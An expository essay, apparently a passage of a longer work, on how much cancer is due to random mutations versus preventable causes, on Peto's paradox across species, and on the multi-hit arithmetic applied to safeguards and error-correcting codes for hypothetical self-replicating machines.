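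The shares of two causes of cancer can add up to more than 100% in the same way. Suppose smoking and drinking each triple the risk of some cancer, and people who do both have nine times the risk. Of every nine cases in people who do both, six would not have happened without smoking, and six would not have happened without drinking. Each habit accounts for 67% of the cases, or 133% in total, but removing both would prevent eight of the nine, or 89%. Brawley made a similar correction to the American Cancer Society's figures at the time. Tobacco accounted for about a third of cancers, and poor nutrition and inactivity for 30%, but he put the total at about half because many smokers are also overweight and inactive.

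Even a single mutation can have two causes. For example, radiation may damage a DNA letter, and the damage may become a permanent mutation only when the cell copies the damaged DNA. Adding up the shares of mutations due to each cause can therefore be misleading, even though each mutation happens only once.

These distinctions are easy to miss. Cancer Research UK amended Walsh's article five days after publishing it, to clarify the difference between mutations and cases. Vogelstein continued to defend the phrase "bad luck", saying in The ASCO Post's *Recognizing major role of random mutations in causing cancer* that the more technical wording "doesn't really roll off the tongue".

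### The case for 70 to 90%

Wu, Powers and colleagues at Stony Brook University (2016) reached a very different figure from the same data on stem-cell divisions. In *Substantial contribution of extrinsic risk factors to cancer development*, they estimated that random errors inside the cell account for less than 10 to 30% of the lifetime risk of many common cancers. They attributed the other 70 to 90% or more to extrinsic factors, such as sunlight, radiation and carcinogens. A commentator quoted by the Science Media Centre noted that the extrinsic share is much smaller for some cancers, and did not think the team was claiming that outside factors cause 70 to 90% of all cancers.

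Wu and colleagues drew a line through the cancers with the lowest risk for their number of stem-cell divisions. They took this line as the most risk that chance could produce and counted all the risk above it as extrinsic. By this estimate, more than 97% of colon cancer risk is extrinsic, as is more than 94% of the risk of pancreatic cancer and of lung cancer in nonsmokers. They repeated the analysis with divisions of all the cells in a tissue, which let them include breast and prostate cancer. The extrinsic share was over 98% for breast cancer and over 99.9% for prostate cancer.

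Estimates for prostate cancer depend heavily on the two groups' assumptions. If 95% of its driver mutations are copying errors and each cancer has three such mutations, at most 15% of prostate cancers contain an environmental driver. Yet Wu and colleagues estimated that nearly all prostate cancers are due to extrinsic factors. Neither group had identified a cause that would settle the disagreement. Tomasetti, Li and Vogelstein counted the unexplained part as copying errors, while Wu and colleagues counted it as extrinsic.

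Noble, Kaltz and colleagues (2016), in *Overestimating the role of environment in cancers*, objected that the Stony Brook line assumes the same risk per division in every tissue. Tissues differ in how many hits their cancers need and in how they are organised, so a cancer can lie above the line for reasons unrelated to the environment. The line is also much flatter than the log-log slope of 1 that the assumption requires. As a result, the estimated extrinsic share of bone cancer is about zero for the arms, head and pelvis but over 77% for the legs, although the obvious reason for more cancer in the legs is that leg bones have about twice as many cells as arm bones.

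Wu and colleagues also calculated how much cancer copying errors should cause under the multi-hit formula. They assumed that a mutation at any of about 20 DNA letters in a gene counts as a hit, so the chance of a hit in that gene is 10⁻⁸ per division. When they assumed that cancer requires three hits, nearly every predicted risk was far below the observed one, and they attributed the difference to extrinsic factors. They tested rates from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁶ and described their conclusion as highly robust, but it is not robust for the colon. The table shows their formula's predictions for the colon, using the 2015 figures of 200 million stem cells and about 5,870 divisions per cell lineage, including divisions during growth. The observed lifetime risk is about 4.5%.

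| Chance of each hit per division | Predicted risk, three hits | Predicted risk, four hits |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.004% | 2 in a billion |
| 10⁻⁷ | 4% | 0.002% |
| 10⁻⁶ | practically certain | 21% |

With three hits and the mutation rate that Wu and colleagues chose, 99.9% of colon cancer risk is extrinsic. If the rate is ten times higher, the share falls to about 12%. The higher rate is plausible, since it corresponds to about 200 DNA letters per gene where a change counts as a hit, and many tumour suppressor genes can be disabled by a change at any of hundreds of letters or by the loss of a piece of chromosome. Clonal growth also acts like a higher mutation rate. Noble and colleagues cite a similar model that fits the same data with an effective rate of about 8 × 10⁻⁶, as long as the number of hits can differ between tissues. They add that this rate may be partly due to the environment,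 so the data cannot separate intrinsic from extrinsic risk.

Another estimate used mutational signatures, the patterns of DNA changes left by particular causes of mutation. Wu and colleagues counted only two of about 30 signatures as intrinsic, because only those two increase steadily with patients' age. By this count, the extrinsic share is around 80 to 90% for colorectal and bladder cancers and close to 100% for lung cancer, but also for thyroid cancer. This method overestimates the extrinsic share, because some signatures that don't track age come from the body's own APOBEC enzymes or from faulty DNA repair.

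To check whether the methods agreed, Noble and colleagues used epidemiological studies to sort cancers by whether more or less than half their risk came from extrinsic causes. Signatures matched this sorting fairly well, with an agreement score of 0.73 out of 1. The line scored 0.15 and the three-hit model −0.63. The best evidence for a large environmental share is therefore the older epidemiological studies, which Wu and colleagues also reviewed. Those studies attribute about 90% of cervical cancers to human papillomavirus, 65 to 80% of stomach cancers to the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, and 65 to 86% of melanomas to sunlight. In their 2018 review, *Evaluating intrinsic and non-intrinsic cancer risk factors*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues still held that non-intrinsic factors drive most cancer risk, but called for estimates that include interactions between causes.

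### What the official estimates count

Health agencies usually report a population attributable fraction, which is the share of cases that would not have occurred if nobody had been exposed to a given cause. If a proportion *p* of people are exposed, and exposure multiplies their risk by *R*, the fraction is

*p* × (*R* − 1) / (1 + *p* × (*R* − 1))

If a quarter of people are exposed to a carcinogen and their risk is five times as high, the exposure accounts for half of all cases. This fraction depends on how common the exposure is as well as how dangerous, so the same carcinogen can account for most cases in one country and few in another. In the case of liver cancer, Tarabichi, Detours and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *A research note regarding "Variation in cancer risk among tissues"* that the 2015 calculation used average American incidence and so left out a large group of cases that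 vaccination can prevent.

The American Cancer Society estimated in 2024 that modifiable causes account for 40% of new cancers and 44% of cancer deaths among US adults aged 30 and over. The estimate uses 2019 data and excludes the common skin cancers other than melanoma. Smoking is the largest cause, at about 19% of cases, and the others include excess weight, alcohol, ultraviolet light, inactivity and infections. In 2017, Cancer Research UK put the figure for the United Kingdom at more than four in ten cases. Golemis, Scheet and colleagues (2018), in *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States*, estimated that prevention and early detection together could cut new adult cancers by at least a third to a half and deaths by at least half. Early detection can also prevent cancer, for instance when a doctor removes a polyp.

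An estimate that 40% of cancers are preventable assumes that we eliminate the known causes entirely. No policy will do that soon, and many of the benefits would take decades to appear, so we will prevent fewer cancers than that over the next few years. But the estimate omits unknown causes, so the other 60% is not the share due to chance. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes the same mistake in breast cancer research, where people took an attributable fraction of 25% for the major risk factors to mean that 75% of cases had no known cause. Chance can also contribute to preventable cases, because a cancer that smoking helped to cause also needed copying errors or other hits.

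Comparisons between places and periods suggest that the preventable share is larger than the known causes imply. According to Golemis and colleagues, the incidence of many cancers differs tenfold or more between countries, and migrants acquire the rates of their new country within a generation. When Japanese people moved to Hawaii, for example, their rates of breast and stomach cancer shifted towards the local ones. Stomach cancer was the leading cause of cancer death in the United States a century ago and has since become much less common, without a deliberate campaign against it. The rate of copying errors cannot have changed enough in a few generations to explain these shifts.

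These comparisons have limits too. Prostate cancer is almost 25 times as common in Australia and New Zealand as in South-Central Asia, but some of that gap reflects how many men get tested. People also could not necessarily reach the lowest national rate by choice. Some breast cancer risk, for instance, depends on when women have children and how many they have.

### Mutations in cells that do not divide

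All these attempts to isolate copying errors assume that mutations accumulate mainly when cells divide, so a cell that stops dividing should largely stop gaining them. Abascal and colleagues tested this directly by developing a way to read single DNA molecules accurately enough to count mutations in cells that never divide (summarised by the French Institut national du cancer, 2021). They found that neurons gain mutations at a constant rate throughout life, about as fast as tissues whose cells divide. Mature blood cells also had about as many mutations as the stem cells that produced them, despite having gone through considerably more divisions.

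*Age-related somatic mutation burden in human tissues* reports that the team measured about 51 new single-letter changes per cell a year in colon crypts (the pits in the lining), 17 in neurons and 2.5 in sperm. The sperm rate is strikingly low, given that the stem cells that produce sperm divide throughout adult life. Even if we double it, because a sperm has half the usual amount of DNA, it is less than a third of the rate for neurons.

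Neither divisions nor years alone can explain these numbers. By most estimates, a blood stem cell divides between one and a few times a year, well below the 10.6 calculated from one 59-year-old man's cells. At about one copying error per division, copying would account for only a small part of the 14 to 17 changes the cell gains each year. A steady gain of about 17 changes a year in every cell, whether or not it divides, would fit both blood stem cells and neurons, but not the colon or sperm. Copying errors could explain the colon's extra changes. By the 2015 estimates, a colon stem cell divides about 73 times a year, so half an error per division would be enough. But no number of divisions can explain why sperm gain so few changes, so tissues must also differ in how much damage their DNA suffers or how well they repair it.

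Mutations caused by DNA damage can increase with either age or the number of cell divisions, depending on how quickly the cell repairs the damage. If 20 DNA letters a year suffer damage that the cell never repairs, and each becomes a mutation the next time the cell copies its DNA, the cell gains 20 mutations a year whether it divides twice or 50 times. If the cell instead repairs each damaged letter within about a day, only damage from the day before a division becomes a mutation, so a cell that divides more often gains more mutations. Mutations that increase steadily with age may therefore still need DNA copying to form, and mutations that increase with divisions may come from damage rather than copying errors.

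Other tissues also show that the type of cell and its surroundings matter. *Single-cell lineage tracing with endogenous markers* describes a study in which Brazhnik and colleagues found more mutations in mature liver cells than in liver stem cells. It also describes a study in which Huang and colleagues sequenced single airway cells from 14 people who had never smoked and 19 smokers. Mutations rose in a straight line with age in both groups, but faster in smokers. Steady exposure to an outside cause can therefore add mutations as regularly as an internal cause does.

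The 66% of mutations that Tomasetti, Li and Vogelstein classed as replicative include those caused by mistakes of the enzymes that copy DNA, but also those caused by the spontaneous chemical decay of DNA letters and by damage from the cell's own metabolism, both of which happen in cells that are not dividing. A more accurate label for the 66% would be mutations without a known environmental or inherited cause. Nobody can avoid most of them at present, although the three researchers suggested that antioxidant drugs might one day reduce the damage from metabolism.

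Cell division can still affect cancer risk even if it causes only some of the mutations. A neuron, for example, almost never becomes cancerous, no matter how many mutations it gains, because it cannot divide.

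## Why do large, long-lived animals not get far more cancer than small ones?

Mice and people get cancer about equally often. But if more cells dividing for longer means more cancer, rates should differ enormously between species, because a whale has millions of times as many cells as a mouse and lives decades longer. Biologists call this discrepancy Peto's paradox, after the Oxford epidemiologist Richard Peto, who described it in 1977.

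### Mice painted with a carcinogen

Peto came to the problem through an experiment on ageing. In *Cancer and ageing in mice and men*, he and his colleagues asked whether cancer is common in old age because old bodies resist it less well, or only because hits have had longer to accumulate. They painted benzpyrene, a carcinogen, on the shaved backs of 950 mice twice a week, starting at 10, 25, 40 or 55 weeks of age. If ageing itself made mice more susceptible, those that started later should have developed tumours after fewer weeks of painting.

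| Age at start | Mice | Mice that developed a large skin tumour | Weeks of painting before a third of mice would have one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 140 | 79% | 64 |
| 25 weeks | 170 | 75% | 64 |
| 40 weeks | 220 | 54% | 68 |
| 55 weeks | 420 | 32% | 66 |

Fewer of the late starters developed tumours only because more of them died of something else first. The last column, which corrects for those deaths, hardly varies. Peto's team concluded that the steep rise of human cancer with age need not come from ageing itself, since older people have also been exposed to carcinogens and copying errors for longer. Benzpyrene was a strong carcinogen, though, and may have masked the effect of any hits that the older mice already had.

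If the number of hits depended only on time, it would be odd for mice to get cancer at all in their two or three years of life. The 1975 paper noted that most species get some cancer in old age, "whether old age occurs at 80 weeks or 80 years". It suggested that evolution controls how fast cells accumulate random changes, perhaps through DNA repair. Peto added body size to the argument in *Epidemiology, multistage models, and short-term mutagenicity tests* (1977, reprinted in 2016). He noted that humans have 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live 30 times as long, according to *Peto's Paradox* (Tollis, Boddy and Maley, 2017).

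### Scaling a mouse up to a human

If human cells were as prone to change as mouse cells, under the multi-hit formula having 1,000 times as many cells would multiply the risk by 1,000. Living 30 times as long would make each hit 30 times as likely in any one line of cells, which would multiply the risk of a cancer that needs *k* hits by another 30ᵏ.

| Hits needed | Increase from extra cells | Increase from extra years | Both together |
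|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 900 | 900,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 27,000 | 27 million |
| 6 | 1,000 | 729 million | 729 billion |

With three or more hits, the extra years matter more than the extra cells. Risk cannot exceed 100%, so these figures compare the expected number of cancers per animal. About 39% of Americans get cancer during their lives. Working backward from that, if cancer took three hits, only about one mouse in 50 million should ever get it.

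Peto's round numbers are, if anything, low. In *Resolving Peto's paradox*, Nunney (2020) compared a 20-gram mouse that lives two years with a 60-kilogram person who lives 80, so the person is 3,000 times as heavy and lives 40 times as long. When he assumed that the mouse had a 1% lifetime risk of colorectal, liver or oesophageal cancer and scaled it up, the predicted risk of each cancer in a human or a blue whale was 100%.

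### What surveys of zoo animals find

For decades, the evidence for the paradox came from a handful of species. *Cancer risk across mammals* (Vincze, Colchero and colleagues, 2021) extended the evidence to 191 species, using zoo records of 110,148 adult mammals and post-mortem reports on 11,840 of them. The share of deaths in those reports that involved cancer ranged from zero in 47 species to 57% in the kowari, a small marsupial. Species that often eat other mammals had the highest risk.

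Each doubling of body mass was associated with about 3% less cancer mortality, and each doubling of adult life expectancy with about a third more. The paper gives the second figure as 25%, but in its example cancer mortality rises from 2.80% to 3.72%. Neither effect was statistically significant. If all cells were equally prone to change, doubling body mass should double the risk, and doubling lifespan should multiply the risk of a three-hit cancer by eight.

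*Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* (Compton, Harris and colleagues, 2023) analysed 16,049 necropsies (examinations after death) of 292 species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians. Each tenfold increase in body mass added 2.1 percentage points to the share of animals with any tumour, benign or malignant. For malignant tumours alone, the increase was 0.65 points and was not statistically significant. It became significant, at 0.68 points, only after adjusting for gestation time, as the summary of the 2025 published version states. Larger animals have longer pregnancies, and species with longer pregnancies get less cancer, which can hide an effect of size.

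Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, reanalysed 263 species from the same collection and reported that bigger vertebrates get more cancer. In birds and mammals, the number of malignant tumours rose with body mass to the power 0.126 (95% interval 0.029 to 0.221). If every cell carried the same risk, the power would be 1. For amphibians and reptiles, they used body length and found a power of 0.403. Mass grows roughly with the cube of length, so this is equivalent to a power of about 0.13 for mass, nearly the same as in birds and mammals.

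The table converts each result into the effect of a 1,000-fold increase in body mass.

| Survey | What it counted | Effect of 1,000 times the body mass |
|---|---|---|
| Equal risk per cell | Any cancer | 1,000 times as much |
| Vincze and colleagues | Deaths involving cancer | About a quarter less, not significant |
| Compton and colleagues | Malignant tumours, allowing for gestation | About 2 percentage points more |
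| Butler and colleagues | Malignant tumours in birds and mammals | 2.4 times as much (1.2 to 4.6) |

The median species in Compton's survey had malignant tumours in 3.2% of its necropsies, according to the American Association for Cancer Research release *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrate Species Decreases With Gestation Time*. An increase of two percentage points is noticeable against that median, but far smaller than a thousandfold increase.

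For this reason, several researchers rejected Butler's title. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, replied that Peto's puzzle was always why cancer risk lacks the huge increase with size that the arithmetic predicts, not why it has no link with size at all. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, made the same objection. Butler's paper also says that large species evolved better control of cell growth and so avoided the expected burden of cancer. The two sides therefore agree on the main point, and the dispute is partly about what to call it.

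### Why the surveys differ

Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, reanalysed both main data sets with a single statistical method. Among mammals, larger species had more malignant tumours in Compton's data but slightly fewer cancer deaths in Vincze's. The method was the same, so the difference must come largely from the data. Vincze's team counted a cancer only if a pathologist thought it had contributed to the death, while Compton's team also counted tumours that may have done no harm. A tumour of a given size is also a smaller burden for a larger animal.

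Small samples add a lot of noise. Many species have only 20 to 40 necropsies, and if 3% of a species get cancer, 20 necropsies will find no cases 54% of the time. Dujon's team tested how much this matters by shuffling the numbers of necropsies among species 50 times while keeping each species' observed cancer rate. In Compton's data, the link between size and malignancy was significant in 42 of the 50 trials for mammals but in only eight for birds. *Life history traits and cancer prevalence in birds*, which covered 108 species, found no link between cancer prevalence and mass or lifespan.

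The estimated effect of body size also depends on the statistical method. Butler's team modelled the number of tumours in each species directly instead of first converting it to a percentage, and argued that percentages understate the effect.

All these surveys rely mainly on captive animals, whose diet, exercise and exposure to infection differ from those in the wild. Compton's team noticed that four of the species with the fewest tumours were wild rodents that had died in the grounds of London Zoo. Captivity may therefore raise cancer rates, though nobody has enough necropsies of wild animals to say by how much.

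### Lowering the rate of each hit

Large animals could offset their extra cells by getting each hit more slowly, by needing more hits, or by restraining the growth of altered clones. We can calculate how large each of these changes would have to be to offset a 1,000-fold increase in cells.

If cancer takes *k* hits, an animal with 1,000 times as many cells must reduce the rate of each hit by a factor of the *k*th root of 1,000 to keep the same risk. That factor is 32 for two hits, 10 for three and 3.2 for six. If the animal also lives 30 times as long, the rate must fall by a further factor of 30. If colon cancer takes three hits, Nunney's body sizes and lifespans imply that human cells would need a mutation rate 578 times lower than that of mouse cells.

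Measured mutation rates do fall, but not that far. *Peto's paradox revisited* (Balmain, 2022) reports that Cagan and colleagues sequenced 208 intestinal crypts from 56 animals of 16 mammal species. Mouse crypts gained 796 mutations per genome a year and human crypts 47, a 17-fold difference. Longer-lived species had lower mutation rates, but the rate had no significant link with body mass.

Slower mutation therefore offsets most of the effect of a longer life, but not the effect of having more cells. Humans live 30 times as long as mice and have a 17-fold lower mutation rate, so a human cell ends life with about 1.8 times as many mutations as a mouse cell (Balmain puts the difference at about threefold). For a three-hit cancer, this reduces the predicted excess in human risk from 27 million-fold to about 5,500-fold, most of which comes from body size.

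Species with higher mutation rates also seem to get more tumours. Compton's team found this link among the nine species for which it had data on both, but the sample was small and the link was not quite significant for malignant tumours alone.

### Requiring more hits

Requiring one more hit for cancer lowers the risk more when that hit is less likely. If a line of stem cells has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the hit during a lifetime, requiring it exactly cancels a 1,000-fold increase in cells. A human colon stem cell has a chance of about 1 in 170, so it would take two extra hits to cancel the same increase. Two would also cover the 5,500-fold excess that remains after accounting for slower mutation.

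Requiring extra hits protects much less if the mutation rate stays high, so it works best combined with a lower mutation rate. When Nunney kept the mouse's mutation rate and gave the cells a human lifespan, each line of cells had about a 1 in 5 chance of getting any given hit, and the colon needed 11 extra hits to bring its cancer risk back to 1%. Nunney judged extra genetic control the most plausible explanation of the paradox, because the changes needed in mutation rate alone were far larger than those observed. The immune system would also have to change far more than observed, destroying all but about seven in a billion colon cancer cells.

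Elephants are the best-known candidates for extra control over cancer. According to Balmain, people have two copies of the tumour suppressor gene *TP53*, while African elephants have 20. An elephant has perhaps 50 to 80 times as many cells as a person, so requiring one extra hit with a probability of 1 in 170 would more than offset the added risk. With so many copies, probably not every one is a full spare that a cell must lose before it can become cancerous.

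Elephants also get cancer. The studies cited in *Paradoxical indeed* found malignant tumours in 0.4% to 14.6% of Asian elephants, and Butler's team found that the elephants' rate was lower than expected but not exceptionally low. The extra genes probably help, but these figures are too uncertain to show by how much.

### Slowing the growth of altered clones

The clones in Armitage and Doll's two-stage model grew by about 13% a year, or 15 doublings in 80 years. For an animal with 1,000 times as many cells to have the same cancer risk at age 80, growth would have to fall to about 2.5% a year, or fewer than three doublings. Longer-lived animals also need slower clone growth, because a clone that doubled 15 times in a mouse's lifetime would double 450 times in a human's at the same rate.

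This defence can also reach a limit. If clones grow by 10% a year, stopping their growth completely reduces incidence at age 60 only 67-fold, so the animal would need another defence as well.

Dujon and colleagues note that in rodent species heavier than 10 kilograms, body cells suppress telomerase. Without this enzyme, chromosome ends shorten with each division until the cell stops dividing. This seems to limit how large a clone can become, but not how fast it grows. It also adds a hit, because a cancer must acquire a way to maintain its chromosome ends. Extra telomerase was one of the five changes that made human airway cells malignant.

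### Why taller people get more cancer

Within a species, larger individuals do get more cancer. Lynch (2025), in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, notes that cancer is more common in taller people, and Nunney reports that human risk rises in proportion to body size for a broad range of cancers. Larger dog breeds also get more cancer than smaller ones.

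The multi-hit formula offers a simple explanation for why taller people get more cancer. People of different heights have much the same mutation rates, need the same number of hits and restrain clones equally well, so they differ mainly in their number of cells. Among adults, weight rises roughly with the square of height, so someone 10% taller has about 21% more cells. If the risk at each age rises in proportion, a lifetime risk of 39% becomes about 45%. Height may also reflect other influences, such as growth hormones in childhood, and their effects can't be separated from that of cell number using the correlation alone.

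Species differ in their defences against cancer because evolution has had time to change them. Nunney estimates that natural selection can strengthen a defence once a cancer reduces reproductive success by more than about 1/(2*N*ₑ), where *N*ₑ is the effective population size, roughly the number of animals that breed. For 10,000 breeding animals, this threshold is 1 in 20,000. A lineage that grows larger over many generations can therefore evolve better protection, but a tall person inherits the same defences as everyone else.

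The height effect also counts against the rival explanation that large animals are safer because their cells have a slower metabolism and so accumulate mutations more slowly. Metabolic rate per cell falls with about the 0.3 power of body mass, both within and between species. If the rate of hits fell in proportion, cancer risk would scale with the number of cells to the power 1 − 0.3*k*, where *k* is the number of hits the cancer takes. For a cancer that takes four hits, a person with 21% more cells would then get about 4% less cancer, whereas taller people actually get more.

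## How many independent safeguards would vast numbers of self-copying machines need?

Larger animals seem to need more hits before one of their cells becomes cancerous, and engineers could use the same defence if they ever built machines that copy themselves. A self-replicating machine gathers materials from its surroundings and builds a working copy of itself, which can do the same. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) recounts a 1972 lecture in which the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined a single "egg" machine whose descendants could build cities and launch spaceships.

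The mathematician John von Neumann had already worked out what a self-copying machine must contain. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, his design has a constructor that builds any machine whose blueprints it receives, a copier that duplicates blueprints, a controller that runs these two in turn, and the blueprints for all three. The copier duplicates blueprints without interpreting them, so it also duplicates any error, which then passes to all of that machine's descendants, just as a mutation passes to a cell's descendants.

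Nobody has built a machine that does all this. Alex Ellery's group at Carleton University in Canada has 3D-printed electric motors and is working on electronics, and Ellery argues in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022) that the rest will follow soon. The metallurgist Peter Marinko is more doubtful. He points out in *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026) that a factory that can make 99% of itself but must import the last 1% stops growing when the imported stock runs out.

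### A cancer of the galaxy

The best-known worry about self-copying machines came from an argument about whether aliens exist. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that a civilisation could explore the galaxy by launching a few self-replicating probes, because each would build more from the raw materials at the next star. Estimates of the time needed range from 4 million to 300 million years, a small part of the galaxy's age. Since no probes are here, Tipler concluded that no other civilisation exists.

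Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that no prudent civilisation would build self-copying probes. According to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe*, they thought the probes were too much like viruses and a danger to their makers and to every species they met. A copying error might remove the limit on a probe's reproduction, and its descendants could then turn all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, calls this scenario a "technological cancer".

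Wiley thinks the risk is small. Sending a probe to every star takes about 10¹¹ copies, whereas a human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions. Even if probes were no better protected than cells, their combined risk across the galaxy would be about 1/100,000 of one person's cancer risk.

That comparison uses the wrong number of divisions, because most of the 10¹⁶ happen in cells whose descendants soon die. Tomasetti and Vogelstein's 2015 estimates imply that the stem cells of the colon and the basal layer of the skin together divide about 5 trillion times in a lifetime, which makes the ratio closer to 1 in 50. But Wiley also did not count the probes' advantage of having short lines of copies. Making 10¹¹ probes takes only about 37 doublings, so each line is about 37 generations long, while a colon stem cell divides nearly 6,000 times. If runaway copying took three hits, each with a chance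 of 10⁻⁷ per copy, the multi-hit formula would give an expected 0.000005 runaway probes. The same formula gives a 4% risk of colon cancer. Wiley's conclusion still holds, mainly because the lines of copies are short.

### Safeguards and the logarithm

The rest of this calculation uses illustrative numbers, because there are no such machines to observe, so nobody has measured how often their safeguards would fail.

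A safeguard is one mechanism that must fail before a machine can copy itself without limit, and an escape is the event in which every safeguard in one line of copies has failed. Suppose a machine has *k* safeguards, and each fails with probability *p* in any one copy, independently of the others. The chance that all of them fail in the same copy is *p*ᵏ, so among *N* copies the expected number of escapes is

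*N* × *p*ᵏ

Let *N* be 10³⁰, about the number of machines descended from one machine after 100 doublings. That many machines the size of bacteria would weigh about a trillion tonnes, so the number suits microscopic machines better than factories on the Moon. Let *p* be one in a million.

| Safeguards | Expected escapes | Chance of at least one escape |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 million | practically certain |
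| 5 | 1 | 63% |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 1 in a million |
| 7 | 10⁻¹² | 1 in a trillion |

To find the number of safeguards for any other case, choose an acceptable expected number of escapes, *r*, and solve for *k*:

*k* = log(*N*/*r*) / log(1/*p*)

With *N* at 10³⁰, *r* at 10⁻⁶ and *p* at 10⁻⁶, this is 36/6, or six safeguards. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of copies, so one extra safeguard is enough for a million times as many machines, or about 20 more doublings. Weak safeguards can also meet the risk limit if there are enough of them. The next table uses a maximum risk of one in a million.

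| Chance that a safeguard fails in one copy | Safeguards for 10¹¹ copies | Safeguards for 10³⁰ copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 17 | 36 |
| 1 in 100 | 9 | 18 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 in a million | 3 | 6 |

### Failures that pass to the next generation

The formula *N* × *p*ᵏ assumes that each copy starts with every safeguard working, even if some of its parent's have failed. But a cell that has lost a tumour suppressor gene passes on the loss. If machines also pass on broken safeguards and never repair them, the failures accumulate over the generations.

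Suppose both machines in each doubling run the same risk of losing a safeguard, as both daughters do when a cell divides. After 100 generations, the chance that a line has lost a given safeguard is about 100 × *p*, or 1 in 10,000. The chance that it has lost all six is (100*p*)⁶, or 10⁻²⁴. Among 10³⁰ lines, about a million machines would therefore escape.

If every generation restores every safeguard, all six must fail in the same copy for a machine to escape. A line has 100 chances for this to happen, each with a probability of 10⁻³⁶, and the expected number of escaped machines across all lines is 0.0001.

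| | Restored in every copy | Inherited and never repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a line loses all six within 100 generations | 10⁻³⁴ | 10⁻²⁴ |
| Expected number of escaped machines | 0.0001 | 1 million |
| First escape expected at about | the 119th doubling | the 84th doubling |
| Safeguards that keep the risk near 1 in a million | 6 | 9 |

The 0.0001 is higher than the risk in the earlier table because it includes the descendants of escaped copies. An escape in an early generation is extremely unlikely but would leave an enormous number of escaped copies, which raises the average. The chance of any escape is about two in a million.

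Real machines could do somewhat better than cells. A cell disappears when it divides, but a machine survives building a copy, and its own blueprint need not change. If only the new machine in each pair were at risk, the average line would include 50 risky copyings instead of 100, and the number of escaped machines would fall from a million to about 20,000. Machines could also do worse. If losing one safeguard let a machine copy itself 10% faster, a line that lost it early would go through 110 doublings while the others went through 100. Like a half-altered clone of cells, it would outgrow the others, in this case by a factor of about 1,000.

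A fault in the first machine would be especially serious. If it started with one safeguard broken, every descendant would have only five left, much as a child who inherits a faulty *RB1* gene has one hit in every cell.

### Blueprints that reject errors

One way to keep a broken safeguard from passing to the next generation is to prevent altered machines from copying themselves. Tipler conceded that mutation was a danger but thought engineers could design machines so that any mutant would be stillborn, and Wiley suggests that "a simple checksum might suffice". A checksum is a short number calculated from a longer message. The machine recalculates it from each new copy of the blueprint and does not build if the result differs from the original.

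A good checksum of *b* binary digits misses a random error about once in 2ᵇ times. Twenty digits would miss about one error in a million, and 100 digits about one in 10³⁰. Adding so few digits to the blueprint makes undetected errors rare, but the check itself can break. A machine that no longer compares the two checksums would accept any blueprint, and if that fault were in its own blueprint, its descendants would inherit it.

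Freitas and Merkle helped draft guidelines for molecular nanotechnology that address this problem. The guidelines recommend that a self-replicating device encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error randomises all of it. A mutation then has no separate check to switch off, because the machine must decrypt the blueprint before it can build anything, and an altered blueprint decrypts to nonsense.

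Freitas and Merkle call a machine "inherently safe" if it cannot survive mutation or evolve, and they think engineers can build such machines by making them simpler than von Neumann's. Von Neumann wanted to know how machines could become more complicated over time, so he designed his to survive some mutations. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler argued that machines are more brittle than organisms and that making them able to evolve would be a separate and difficult goal.

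Avida, a computer simulation in which programs copy themselves, provides some support for this. *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019) cites experiments showing that a program can copy itself without being able to evolve, for instance because every possible mutation stops it copying. But a real machine with a long blueprint has far more possible mutations than anyone could test one by one.

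### Codes that repair errors

Error-correcting codes add enough redundant information to repair a damaged blueprint, whereas a checksum only detects the damage. The simplest such code is repetition. Ellery and Eiben suggest that a machine carry perhaps five copies of its genes, modeled on the Space Shuttle's five computers, and take a majority vote.

The multi-hit arithmetic applies here too, because the vote goes wrong only if at least three of the five copies have an error at the same position. There are 10 ways to choose three copies out of five, so if each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of an error there, the chance of a wrong result is about 10 × (10⁻⁶)³, or 10⁻¹⁷. The machine must also use the vote to correct the minority copies before passing them on. Over 100 generations, the chance of a wrong result at a given position is about 10⁻¹⁵ with this correction and 10⁻¹¹ without it.

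Repetition makes the blueprint five times as long, and other codes give better protection with less added data. One code that spacecraft use adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data and can repair up to 16 wrong symbols in the block, so a block is beyond repair only if at least 17 are wrong. Even if one symbol in 1,000 were wrong, only about one block in 10²⁵ would have that many errors. Ellery and Eiben note that the overhead of error correction grows linearly as the error rate falls exponentially, the same logarithmic relationship as for adding safeguards.

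A longer blueprint needs better codes. Ellery and Eiben say that spacecraft routinely achieve one error per billion bits and that one per 10¹⁵ would be desirable for a lunar machine. With a billion-bit blueprint, the spacecraft rate would average one error per copy, and the lunar target would average one per million copies. Each of their machines makes two offspring per generation, so the population triples each time and would reach about 1.6 million in 13 generations. Even at the lunar target, one or two of those machines would start with a new error. Ellery and Eiben accept that such codes slow evolution but might not stop it.

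Ellery (2024), in *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI* (extraterrestrial intelligence), disputes Sagan's assumption that probes must evolve, because error-correcting codes can make copying errors as rare as the designer likes. The codes also take little energy, since repairing a bit only means flipping it, whereas a cell has to physically repair its DNA. Ellery adds that a probe's descendants need only 23 generations to fill the galaxy, and that designers could give extra protection to critical instructions such as the number of offspring. If the number of probes triples each generation, 23 generations make 94 billion probes, roughly one for each star. With so few generations, four safeguards that each fail once in a million copies would keep the risk below one in a million, even if every failure were inherited.

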